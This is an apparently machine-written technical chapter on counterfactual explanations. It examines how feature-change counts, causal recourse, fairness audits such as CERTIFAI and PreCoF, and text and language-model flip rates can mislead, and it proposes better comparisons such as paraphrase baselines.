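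The paper acknowledges that replacing values with the mean may bias the test results. As with a median background in SHAP, replacing a value that is already average changes nothing, so the tests favour rankings that put the patient's unusual values first. Replacing several values at once can also create a patient unlike anyone in the training data. A more convincing evaluation would repeat the tests with values from randomly chosen patients and check whether the order of the methods stays the same. For the Diabetes model, one could also compare each ranking with the logistic regression's coefficients.

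### Costs and inherited faults

A useful way to compare these measures is to ask what each does with a feature that the model ignores but the generator changes anyway. In the table, K is the number of features that a counterfactual changes, and d is the number of features in the data:

| Measure | What it adds to the count | Extra predictions | Score for an ignored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change size | size of the change | none | can be high |
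| Greedy CFI | effect on the score along one path | about K²/2 per counterfactual | 0 |
| CounterShapley | average effect on the score over all orders | about 2^K per counterfactual | 0 |
| BoCSoR | whether the new prediction depends on the change | d per counterfactual, after its own search | 0 |
| CID | comparison with failed changes | none, after collecting the failures | near 0, apart from noise |

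CounterShapley's running time depends almost entirely on the generator. A counterfactual with four changes has 16 combinations of changes, and one with fifteen has 32,768. BoCSoR's search needs only 100 predictions per input with ten neighbours and ten points per line. But its first step compares every input in one class with every input in the other, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples that part of the work. CID's running time depends mainly on the search, and the genetic search took more than five times as long as the random one.

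No measure in the table can credit a feature that the generator never changes, whether because the user froze it or because the search found an easier way to change the prediction. Each measure also depends on which of the possible counterfactuals the generator tends to return. Even if CounterShapley divides the credit within each counterfactual perfectly, its average can be misleading when the generator returns mostly one kind. BoCSoR replaces the generator with its own search, which also favours some counterfactuals because it considers only straight lines towards existing records. A point on such a line may be meaningless if it falls between two categories, such as half married and half single.

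BoCSoR's fourth step can also be used alone to check counterfactuals from any generator. For 2,000 counterfactuals with four changes each, undoing the changes one at a time takes 8,000 predictions. An analyst can then report how often each feature changed and how often the new prediction depended on that change. In DiCE's introductory tutorial, the frequency of dependence would be zero for age and weekly hours, which the random forest never received. If a feature that the model does use changes often but the prediction rarely depends on it, the generator may have changed it needlessly, or another change in the same counterfactual may have been enough without it. Changing the feature alone in the original input helps to distinguish these cases.

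## Protected features, proxies and causal claims about the world

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who has £10,000 in savings but accepts her when we change that figure to £12,000. Because we changed only that figure, the result shows that it affects the model's output. It does not show that the applicant would get the loan by saving another £2,000, since her other details may change while she saves. It also does not show that savings make people more likely to repay. Those two claims are about the world, and rerunning the model cannot test them.

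Every valid counterfactual supports a causal claim about the combined effect of its changes on the model's output. This is easily mistaken for a claim about the world. In the CERTIFAI paper, Sharma and colleagues explain in a footnote that their use of "counterfactual" involves no causal assumptions. Yet their sample explanation for a diabetes patient is that she would not have been at risk of the disease if her glucose had been lower. Their neural network supports only the weaker claim that it would have classified her as not at risk.

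### Income that acts through savings

Claims about the world require a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes and a remainder for everything else. Suppose that people's savings depend on their income:

savings = 0.3 × income + U

Here U covers all other influences on savings, such as an inheritance. The lender's model uses only savings and accepts anyone with at least £12,000. The applicant earns £30,000 and has £10,000 in savings, so her U is £1,000.

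A generator that avoids useless changes will alter the applicant's savings in every counterfactual and her income in none. The change frequency is then 1 for savings and 0 for income, which is correct for this model. But if she earned £37,000, her savings would be 0.3 × £37,000 + £1,000 = £12,100, and the lender would accept her. Raising her income would therefore change the decision even though the model doesn't use income.

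A high frequency can be just as misleading about the real outcome. The applicant could borrow £2,000 from a relative and pay it into her account. The model would then accept her, but she would be no better able to repay the loan. Barocas and colleagues treat this gaming as one case of a wider problem. There are usually several ways to change a feature's value, and an explanation that gives only the new value does not distinguish between them.

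### Causal recourse

Recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse a decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed searching for these actions directly instead of reading them off a counterfactual. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender approves if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual could add $25,000 to the salary or $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total, so a $10,000 raise is enough.

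The calculation has three steps:

1. Use the applicant's actual values to find the remainder: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $225,000.

The search then looks for the set of actions that flips the prediction with the least effort. Karimi and colleagues measured the effort of an action as the size of the change divided by the feature's range. On this measure, adding $5,000 to the balance takes about twice as much effort as raising the salary by $10,000. The action that takes the least effort changes only the salary, but the closest counterfactual changes only the balance, so a count based on closest counterfactuals would give this applicant's salary a frequency of zero.

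Karimi and colleagues also proved that making the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not affect any others. Otherwise the person may do more than necessary, as in the salary example, or may fail. They describe rice farmers who move their paddy to higher ground because a counterfactual recommends it. The new site is also colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve.

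One test of the method used German credit data with four features, which were gender, age, credit amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the closest counterfactual changed only his age, to 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the study's measure, this took 42 per cent less effort than the change in age. Across 50 refused applicants, the actions from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39 per cent more effort than those from the causal method with a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree.

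These figures illustrate the method more than they test it, because the method minimises the same cost that the researchers used for the comparison. It could not have come out worse than an ordinary counterfactual that worked. The savings also depend on the accuracy of the causal model. Karimi and colleagues chose which features affect which and fitted the equations by linear regression, and a real applicant's circumstances may not follow those equations.

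The same change can also be harder for some people than for others. Barocas and colleagues point out that changing jobs might be easy for one applicant and very hard for another who is ill or has a new baby. To give good advice, a lender would need to know about applicants' health, family and future plans, and collecting that information would invade the privacy of the people it is meant to help.

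Causal recourse also needs a third category besides frozen and free features. An applicant cannot set her own credit score, but it may rise when she increases her savings. Karimi and colleagues call such a feature mutable but not actionable, whereas race is neither. If a user freezes the credit score in an ordinary generator, the generator holds it fixed, as it would race, and excludes every route to approval that would raise the score indirectly.

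### Combinations that do not occur

Changing some inputs while holding the rest fixed can create a person who could not exist. For the 41-year-old man in the census data, four of the five counterfactuals changed his relationship from "unmarried" to "husband". The researchers had frozen his marital status, so he was still recorded as not married. The model did return the new prediction for those values, but it will rarely receive such a record in practice, and with few similar people in the training data, its output there may be arbitrary.

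Real actions often change several features at once. In one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, a lender's model uses income and time in the current job. Suppose £1,000 of income is worth 1 point and a year in the job is worth 2, and the earlier applicant is 8 points short. According to one counterfactual, she would qualify with £8,000 more income. If she gets it by leaving a job she has held for five years, she gains 8 points but loses 10, which leaves her 10 points short. If she instead stays for two more years and gets a £2,000 rise each year, she gains 4 points from income and 4 from the extra time. She then qualifies with £4,000 more income, half the increase in the counterfactual.

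Many generators therefore favour realistic combinations, but this can distort a count. If the generator in the savings example had to keep income in line with savings, every counterfactual would raise both. Income would then have a frequency of 1 even though the model does not use it. To find out which features a model uses, an analyst has to accept some unrealistic inputs. Advice to an applicant should be realistic and also something she can act on. Somebody with her profile and a higher credit score may well exist, but she cannot raise her score just by deciding to.

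### Accident severity and antidepressants

Keshtmand and colleagues describe features in their accident data as contributors to accident severity. They infer from the frequencies for accidents in rain that drivers need enough experience to cope with bad weather. They also speculate about overconfident drivers and, on that basis, propose retesting people some years after they get their licence.

The frequencies support only the narrower claim that the random forest often switched from "severe" to "minor" when the search changed these features along with others. The result on experience could have other explanations. The dataset contains only accidents, so if experienced drivers avoid many of the minor ones, a larger share of their accidents will be severe, even if experience never makes an accident worse. Experienced drivers also tend to be older, so the forest may have learned something about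 age, which the search could not change. The paper does call for causal methods and expert involvement before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Qin, Chignell and colleagues (2025) make much stronger causal claims in *Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)*. They used data on 1,468 participants in ten randomised trials of the antidepressant duloxetine and other treatments. They trained a random forest to predict whether a patient was on an SSRI or an SNRI, two common classes of antidepressant, from 17 symptom scores recorded before treatment. They then generated ten counterfactuals per patient with DiCE. Depressed mood had the highest global frequency and weight loss the lowest. They conclude that the method reveals the causal relationship between symptoms and the class of drug that clinicians prescribe, and that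 it could help clinicians tailor treatment.

In a randomised trial, however, chance decides who gets which drug, so the patients' symptoms cannot have influenced the choice within each trial. The forest could still find a pattern, perhaps because trials of different drugs admitted different patients, or because some doctors adjusted the dose to the symptoms.

The dose matters because the researchers used it to define the two classes. Duloxetine is an SNRI, but they counted a patient on 60 mg or less as taking an SSRI. According to their table, 1,070 participants took a drug marketed as an SNRI, yet only 347 are labeled "SNRI". At least 723 of the 1,121 people labeled "SSRI" therefore took an SNRI.

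The forest's accuracy of about 85 per cent is also doubtful. Qin and colleagues balanced the classes by creating artificial patients from similar real ones. Their evaluation includes 1,121 cases of each class, so 774 of the SNRI cases were artificial, and the forest had probably trained on records much like them.

The frequencies show only that this forest often changed its label in counterfactuals that altered the depressed-mood score, not why clinicians choose a drug or which drug would help a patient. One of the published counterfactuals switches the label to "SNRI" by making a patient's appetite and insomnia worse. The paper presents such scenarios as a way to find feasible treatment options, but no clinician would want to worsen these symptoms.

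The same trials recorded symptoms before and after treatment, so researchers could use them to answer a more useful causal question by comparing, within each trial, how much patients with a given symptom improved on each drug. Random assignment would be a strength of the data for this comparison.

### How lay people read the explanations

People may draw conclusions about the world even from an explanation that is only about the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two online experiments with adults in the UK and Ireland.

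In the first experiment, 93 people read that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors that might be related to it. Some factors were plausible causes, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as an office plant, or were more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups:

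- The control group (30 people) read nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31 people) read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32 people) also saw a counterfactual for each factor. For example, the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to raise his salary. The recommendation rating measured causal belief.

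Recommendations were higher in the explanation group than in either of the others (p < 0.001 for both), while the control and prediction groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). The explanations did not significantly change how well people expected the factors to predict salary, compared with seeing the prediction alone (p = 0.36), so people did not simply come to think of the factors as better predictors. The overall effect was small (group membership accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation) and was not significant for education and employment sector, which most people already regarded as causes.

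The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and added a warning for half of them, making six groups of 44 to 46. In the explanation group, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. This warning lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level in the prediction groups.

But Tešić and Hahn report that recommendations were still higher in the warned group than in both control groups (p ≤ 0.002). The warning seems to have removed the extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of hearing about an AI prediction at all.

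Tešić and Hahn wrote the explanations themselves and showed them one factor at a time, so a chart of change frequencies might have a larger or smaller effect. Participants also saw the warning again before the questions, so it was more prominent than a caveat in an appendix. Anyone who publishes a frequency chart could put a similar warning beside it.

### Frozen features in a bias audit

Keshtmand and colleagues froze the driver's age and sex, so their results cannot show whether the forest treats older drivers or women differently. Freezing such features makes sense when the explanations are meant as advice, because a loan applicant cannot become younger, but an audit for discrimination has to let them vary.

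However, leaving a protected feature free to change may not be enough. Barocas and colleagues object that counterfactuals favour the features that are easiest to change, so they might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and even lead the applicant to believe that the outcome was under her control. American credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and the official guidance suggests a different way to find them, which is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. This can identify a factor that would be very hard to change, which the applicant may need to know about to contest the decision.

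Sharma and colleagues test for direct use of a protected feature by running CERTIFAI's search twice, once with the feature frozen and once with it free. If the closest counterfactual is nearer when the feature can change, they count this as evidence that the model is unfair to that person. They ran the test for race and gender on 100 people from the census data with unfavourable predictions, and published three results. They report fitness, which is 1 divided by the distance, so the distances are:

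| Person | Protected feature | Distance when frozen | Distance when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Gender | 2.44 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Race | 1.23 | 1.23 |

For the first two people, the distance fell by 28 and 34 per cent. With an exact search, any fall would prove that the model uses the protected feature. But CERTIFAI's genetic search is partly random and might find a closer counterfactual the second time by luck, so an auditor should repeat both searches with several seeds.

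A closest counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant, although Sharma and colleagues interpret the third result as evidence that the model was fair to that person. Changing only the protected feature and rerunning the model is a simpler and more sensitive test.

CERTIFAI also compares groups by burden, the average distance from a group's members to their closest counterfactuals. In the census data, burden was higher for Black people and for those recorded as "other" than for the remaining racial groups. Burden can reveal a disadvantage that arises through a proxy, but it does not identify the features responsible.

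### Comparing the features that flip each group's predictions

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) test separately for direct and indirect discrimination. To test for direct discrimination, they train a model with the protected feature included and count the people with an unfavourable prediction who would get a favourable one if only that feature changed.

For indirect discrimination, they remove the protected feature and retrain the model. They then change each remaining feature j on its own and calculate, for each group g,

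CoF(j, g) = (refused members of g for whom changing j alone flips the prediction) / (refused members of g)

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

Goethals and colleagues search exhaustively, trying up to ten common values for each categorical feature and the deciles for each numeric one. CoF is therefore closer to a necessity score with one counterfactual per person than to an ordinary change frequency. *On Explaining Unfairness*, a 2024 overview, describes PreCoF more broadly as comparing how often features change in each group's counterfactuals, which an analyst could do with any counterfactual generator. Goethals and colleagues tried this with one called NICE and found mostly the same patterns, but their exhaustive search was better at finding direct discrimination.

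They illustrate the method with ten pupils and a model that predicts a fail for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model fails four girls, who all attend School 2 and have a high IQ. It also fails three boys, one because of his school, one because of his IQ and one for both reasons.

| Feature | Girls whose prediction it flips | Boys whose prediction it flips | PreCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
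| School | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | +0.67 |
| IQ | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |
| Hobby | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Hobby is the best proxy for gender in this data, since all the boys play basketball or football and all the girls prefer dance or music. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) defines proxy features as features from which some function can obtain the protected information, and hobby fits this definition. But the model does not use hobby, so hobby cannot be why more girls fail. An older statistical measure of discrimination would let hobby account for the whole gap in pass rates, but PreCoF correctly attributes none of it to hobby.

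Goethals and colleagues then trained random forests on five real datasets. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, in percentage points. The "leading feature" is the one with the highest PreCoF:

| Prediction | Protected group | Flipped by the protected feature alone (protected group, others) | Leading feature | Gap with protected feature | Gap without it | Gap without the leading feature either |
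|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Women | 13, 1 | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| No reoffending (Catalonia) | Foreigners | 7, 0 | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Low-crime community | Black communities | 0, 0 | Children of never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Good school grades | Girls | 0, 3 | School | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Non-white students | 45, 3 | Law school entrance test | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

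The counts of direct discrimination are hard to compare because most of them come without the number of people refused. In the Catalan data, it was 7 of 28 foreigners. (The gap of 11.9 points in the same row may be an error, since the published rates for the two groups differ by only 6.0 points.)

Removing the protected feature did not reliably reduce the gap. For income, removal made almost no difference because the model could still use features such as relationship status, where only men have the value "husband". For school grades, the gap nearly tripled. Girls had higher average grades than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. The model discriminated directly against three boys when gender was available. After gender was removed, the model could no longer account for girls' higher average grades, and its predictions for them depended more on their school.

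The national group was almost a copy of foreign status, and removing it nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Removing the leading feature from the crime data did not change the gap, because other columns carried much of the same information. A feature with a low PreCoF could also become important after an auditor removes the feature ranked above it, so the auditor should retrain and repeat the test after each removal.

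### What a group difference can miss

A group difference can also arise because one group's refused members are closer to the decision boundary. In a separate dataset on reoffending, every feature had a higher CoF for defendants who were not African American. More African American defendants needed two or more changes, and PreCoF searches only for single changes. In the law school data, the entrance test was the only feature with a higher CoF for non-white students.

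An auditor can separate the two effects by looking only at people whose prediction would flip if some single feature changed. Suppose that this group includes 80 per cent of refused white applicants and 40 per cent of refused non-white applicants, and that changing the test score alone would flip the prediction for 40 per cent of all refused white applicants and 30 per cent of all refused non-white applicants. Within the group, changing the score then works for half of the white applicants and three quarters of the non-white applicants, even though the score's PreCoF is −10 points, which suggests no problem. The auditor should report both comparisons, along with the share of refused white and non-white applicants whose prediction no single change can flip.

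Goethals and colleagues also advise against requiring realistic counterfactuals in an audit. If all the men in a hiring dataset are tall and all the women are short, a tall woman looks implausible, and a generator that avoids implausible records will never change a woman's height. The count would then miss the feature that excludes women. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) describes generators designed to give protected groups similar changes. These may produce fairer advice, but an auditor would learn little from comparing their change frequencies between groups, because the generators have already reduced the differences.

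These tests examine only the model. In the direct test on the census data, "if you had been a man" means changing only the column for sex, so a woman recorded as a wife becomes a man recorded as a wife. Goethals and colleagues distinguish this from counterfactual fairness, an earlier definition that requires a person's prediction to stay the same in a world where they belong to another group. In that world, the woman's occupation, income and relationship status might also differ, and working out how requires a causal model. Goethals and colleagues avoid using one because causal models rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

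PreCoF also doesn't establish whether a model's use of the features it finds is justified. Goethals and colleagues give the example of height, which may be a reasonable criterion for hiring firefighters but is unlikely to be one for hiring a chief executive. The same gap between men and women could appear in both cases, with height at the top of PreCoF's list. The employer would have to justify the criterion with evidence about the job, which the model's counterfactuals do not contain.

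## Text classifiers and language models

In a table of loan applicants, everyone has an income, so any counterfactual could change it. A document contains only a tiny fraction of the words a text classifier has learned, so how often a word changes depends on how many documents contain it and how the classifier uses it. Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question.

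### Removing words

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), defined an explanation of a document's class as a minimal change set that only deletes words. Their search, SEDC, first tries removing each word alone. It then takes the set of removals that moved the classifier's score furthest towards the other class, tries removing each remaining word as well, and repeats. They proved that for a linear classifier, the first explanation SEDC finds is as small as possible.

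SEDC was tested on web pages that a classifier had labelled as adult content so that advertisers could avoid them. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. Removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" from one page changed its label. With a limit of 30 words, SEDC found an explanation for 84 per cent of pages, and the smallest explanation had 15 words on average.

Martens and Provost also combined the explanations, taking up to ten for each of 100 pages and ranking words by how often they occurred. The top five were "adult", "age", "enter", "site" and "sex". "Age" and "enter" make sense because many adult sites open with a page that asks visitors to confirm their age.

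They then checked how many of the pages they could explain using only the top words of a ranking. Ranking words by the classifier's own weights took more than 2,000 words to explain half the pages. Ranking them by how often they appeared in explanations did much better, but those explanations came from the same 100 pages. They used only 810 different words, so the full list was certain to cover every page that had an explanation. Testing the rankings on new pages would have been fairer.

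Near-duplicate explanations can also inflate the count. For one page, the first three explanations share six words and differ only in whether the seventh is "ac", "access" or "all", so each shared word is counted three times. Counting a word at most once per page would avoid this. The count also gives extra weight to the classifier's mistakes, because SEDC found explanations for 90 per cent of the pages wrongly labelled as adult but only 76 per cent of those labelled correctly.

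### Replacing words

Newer generators replace words instead of deleting them, and often replace more than necessary. Bhan, Chesneau and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance*, therefore score each replacement. Their generator, TIGTEC, replaces one word at a time until the label flips. A replacement's score is how much it lowers the function that the search minimizes, which combines the classifier's score with the distance in meaning from the original text. The method shares its name with the CFI methods for tables, but the calculations differ.

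In one film review, TIGTEC made nine replacements to turn a negative prediction into a positive one. Replacing "crap" with "world" lowered the cost sharply, while replacing "oh" with "no" hardly affected it. As with greedy CFI, the effect measured for each replacement depends on the order of the changes.

A second version of the score uses the classifier's gradients along a straight line between the numerical representations of the two texts. The researchers compared the versions on 982 counterfactuals for film reviews and 419 for film synopses. The Spearman correlations between their rankings were only 0.26 and 0.42, so the choice of version strongly affects the ranking.

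Bhan and colleagues compute a global score for each pair of words by adding up its scores over the whole dataset. Replacing "good" with "bad" counts towards the same pair as the reverse. The highest-scoring pairs for film reviews included best/worst, good/bad and liked/hated. A pair that occurs 100 times with an average score of 0.1 gets the same total as one that occurs 20 times with an average of 0.5. They acknowledge that this favours frequent replacements, and argue that rare ones reveal less about the classifier overall. That is reasonable for a summary of its typical behaviour, but someone looking for words that trigger unusual errors could miss them.

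### Common and rare words

Suppose a generator edits one word in 50 of the 1,000 documents that contain it, and another word in 40 of the 50 that contain it. The first word has the higher count, but its rate is 5 per cent, against 80 per cent for the second. Ranking by rate, however, can rank rare words too high, because a word that occurs in a single document and changes there has a rate of 100 per cent.

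In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied this problem with anchors, which are words that usually preserve the prediction if they are kept while other words change. The same arithmetic applies to edits that flip the prediction. For Amazon toy reviews that a classifier labelled as genuine, ranking by the square root of the count put "not", "but", "it" and "the" at the top, while ranking by rate put "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" there.

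Their solution compares a word's share of all anchor occurrences, a, with its share of all other occurrences, b. The score is

a/α − (1/α − 1)b

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. They set α to 0.5, which gives 2a − b. To apply this to the example, suppose that there are 1,000 edited and 20,000 unedited word occurrences in total, and that no word occurs twice in a document:

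| | Common word | Less common word | Word seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contain it | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Documents in which it changes | 50 | 40 | 1 |
| Rate | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2a − b | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.002 |
| Lower end of 95% interval for the rate | 4% | 67% | 21% |

The formula puts the less common word first, but it only partly removes the advantage of common words. The generator edits 4.8 per cent of all word occurrences, so the common word changes at almost exactly the average rate, but it still scores two thirds as much as a word that changes 80 per cent of the time. When a word changes at exactly the average rate, a equals b and the score is the word's share of the text. Ranking by the lower end of a confidence interval for the rate, as in the last row, avoids rewarding words for being common and still prevents a word that occurs only once from coming first.

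To compare the rankings, Mor and colleagues removed the top 20 words from the documents and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. Ranking by rate did worst, while their formula and the square root of the count did about equally well. This test favours common words, since removing a rare word leaves most documents unchanged. The main evidence for their formula is therefore its word lists, which contain fewer words such as "the".

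### Editing the qualities of a text

Qualities such as tone or clarity do not belong to any single word, so researchers test them by asking a language model to rewrite the text. If they attempt the same set of rewrites on every text, common and rare qualities get equal numbers of attempts, which removes the base-rate problem.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, applied counterfactual explanations to reward models, which score responses to a prompt and help developers train language models. For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o to make the preferred one worse, and separately the rejected one better, on each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which its rewrite reverses the reward model's preference. This is closer to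 a necessity score than to a change frequency, because the researchers choose which attribute to change and also count the rewrites that don't reverse the preference.

They drew 500 comparisons from each of three datasets and kept those on which three small reward models agreed. On a dataset of harmful requests, when GPT-4o made the preferred responses worse, one model was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and whether the response avoided answering. Its ranking of the attributes had Kendall correlations of only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. This model was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, which suggests that the flip rates reflected a real difference between the models.

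The rankings also depended on whether responses were rewritten to be worse or better. For the same model and dataset, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. Averaging them would hide this difference.

The attributes also overlap. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, the rewrites for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance all improved the rejected response by arguing against the betting, and all raised its reward. A count would treat this one change in content as evidence for five attributes. The instructions made this more likely because they required GPT-4o to make the response better or worse than its rival overall, as well as on the chosen attribute.

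An edit that adds only one phrase is easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some reward models gave higher scores to responses containing "the hell". They compared 110 polite responses, such as "What do you mean?", with versions that included the phrase. Three small models preferred the rude version in 75, 51 and 56 per cent of cases, and two larger models did so in 30 and 15 per cent. With 110 comparisons, the margin of error around 50 per cent is about 9 points, so only the 75 per cent result is clear evidence of a general preference for the rude version.

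### Rewrites that change several things

A language model asked to change one quality of a text can also change others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a deliberately irrelevant quality, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added to the reviews that started with one. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores makes it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

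The researchers' solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel, but the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average if the side effects of a rewrite do not depend on its direction and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption fails if, for example, the language model adds bullet points when it lengthens a response and removes them when it shortens one.

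Even if both assumptions hold, the proof covers average rewards, not flip counts. Correcting typos might add 2 points to each rewrite's reward, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if only one rewrite would otherwise have outscored a competing response, the extra points could put both above it, and the count would miss a flip.

For real reward models, comparing the average rewards of long and short responses gave a much higher estimate of the preference for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent bias towards long responses may come from other differences between the texts.

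### Random answers

For language models, researchers often report the label flip rate, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as the share of edited questions whose answer differs from the original answer. Because these models usually generate text partly at random, some answers would differ even without an edit.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

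Two separate answers to the original question would differ with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38 per cent. An answer to the original and an answer to the swapped version would differ with probability 0.26 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.70, or 60 per cent. The swap clearly matters, but answers would differ nearly two thirds as often without it.

It is better to compare the full distributions of answers. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question and measured the effect of an edit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

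Σ P′(y) log(P′(y)/P(y)), summed over the possible answers y

where P and P′ are the answer probabilities before and after the edit. The divergence is zero if they are identical, and about 0.42 for the nursing example. Since 50 answers still leave some noise, the researchers also pooled information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates steadier but can understate an unusually large effect.

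Matton and colleagues applied this to 30 questions about social stereotypes. In one, a low-income man at a bake sale was asking for help with measurements while a rich man checked the oven, and the model was asked which man was incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and their tasks only 0.03. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" originally, but often chose the man asking for help once the researchers removed the information about wealth. They attribute this to safety training, which may make the model more cautious when a question mentions social identity. Removing a concept can therefore test different behaviour from swapping its value, so the two should be counted separately.

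Removing a concept can also have too little effect if the rest of the text still implies it. For example, a mention of pregnancy may make a patient's sex obvious even without the word "woman". The two cues are backups for each other, like the guarantor and the collateral, and finding them requires editing both at once. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated concepts for this reason.

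### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even with repeated answers, harmless changes in wording may also affect a model's output. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven.

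The comparison is fair only if both edits change similar amounts of text. In a test with a small Llama model, the flip rate on one question about patient care rose from 6 per cent when paraphrases changed 5 per cent of the text to 14 per cent when they changed 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the targeted edit by the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that change.

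A re-examination of a study of 100 patient descriptions used matched paraphrases for comparison. The study had tested four edits, including swapping the patient's gender and adding expressive language, on three questions about care. With two Llama models, this gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than random variation between answers. Only 2 of those 14 effects were larger than the effect of a paraphrase, and neither of the two gender edits had a significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase in any combination.

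This does not show that the models ignored gender. With 100 descriptions, the tests could easily miss a modest effect, and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning. Even with 919 questions, the 0.8-point difference between the gender swap and the paraphrase has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The flip rates could also be similar even if paraphrases change answers in no particular direction while a gender swap consistently changes them in one direction.

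Yang and colleagues also found a consistent effect when Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. Most biographies were so far from the decision boundary that this shift rarely changed the answer, so counting flips alone would have made the bias look negligible.

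Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *perturber* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced words with ones people easily confuse with them. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the models tested, yet about fifty answers changed for each model, because the replacements corrected some answers and made others wrong.

For each question, an analyst should ask the original, a matched paraphrase and the targeted edit several times each. The useful flip rate is the edit's flip rate minus the paraphrase's, reported with its margin of error. If the model provides answer probabilities, the analyst should also report their average change in each direction, since a small but consistent bias may flip almost no answers.
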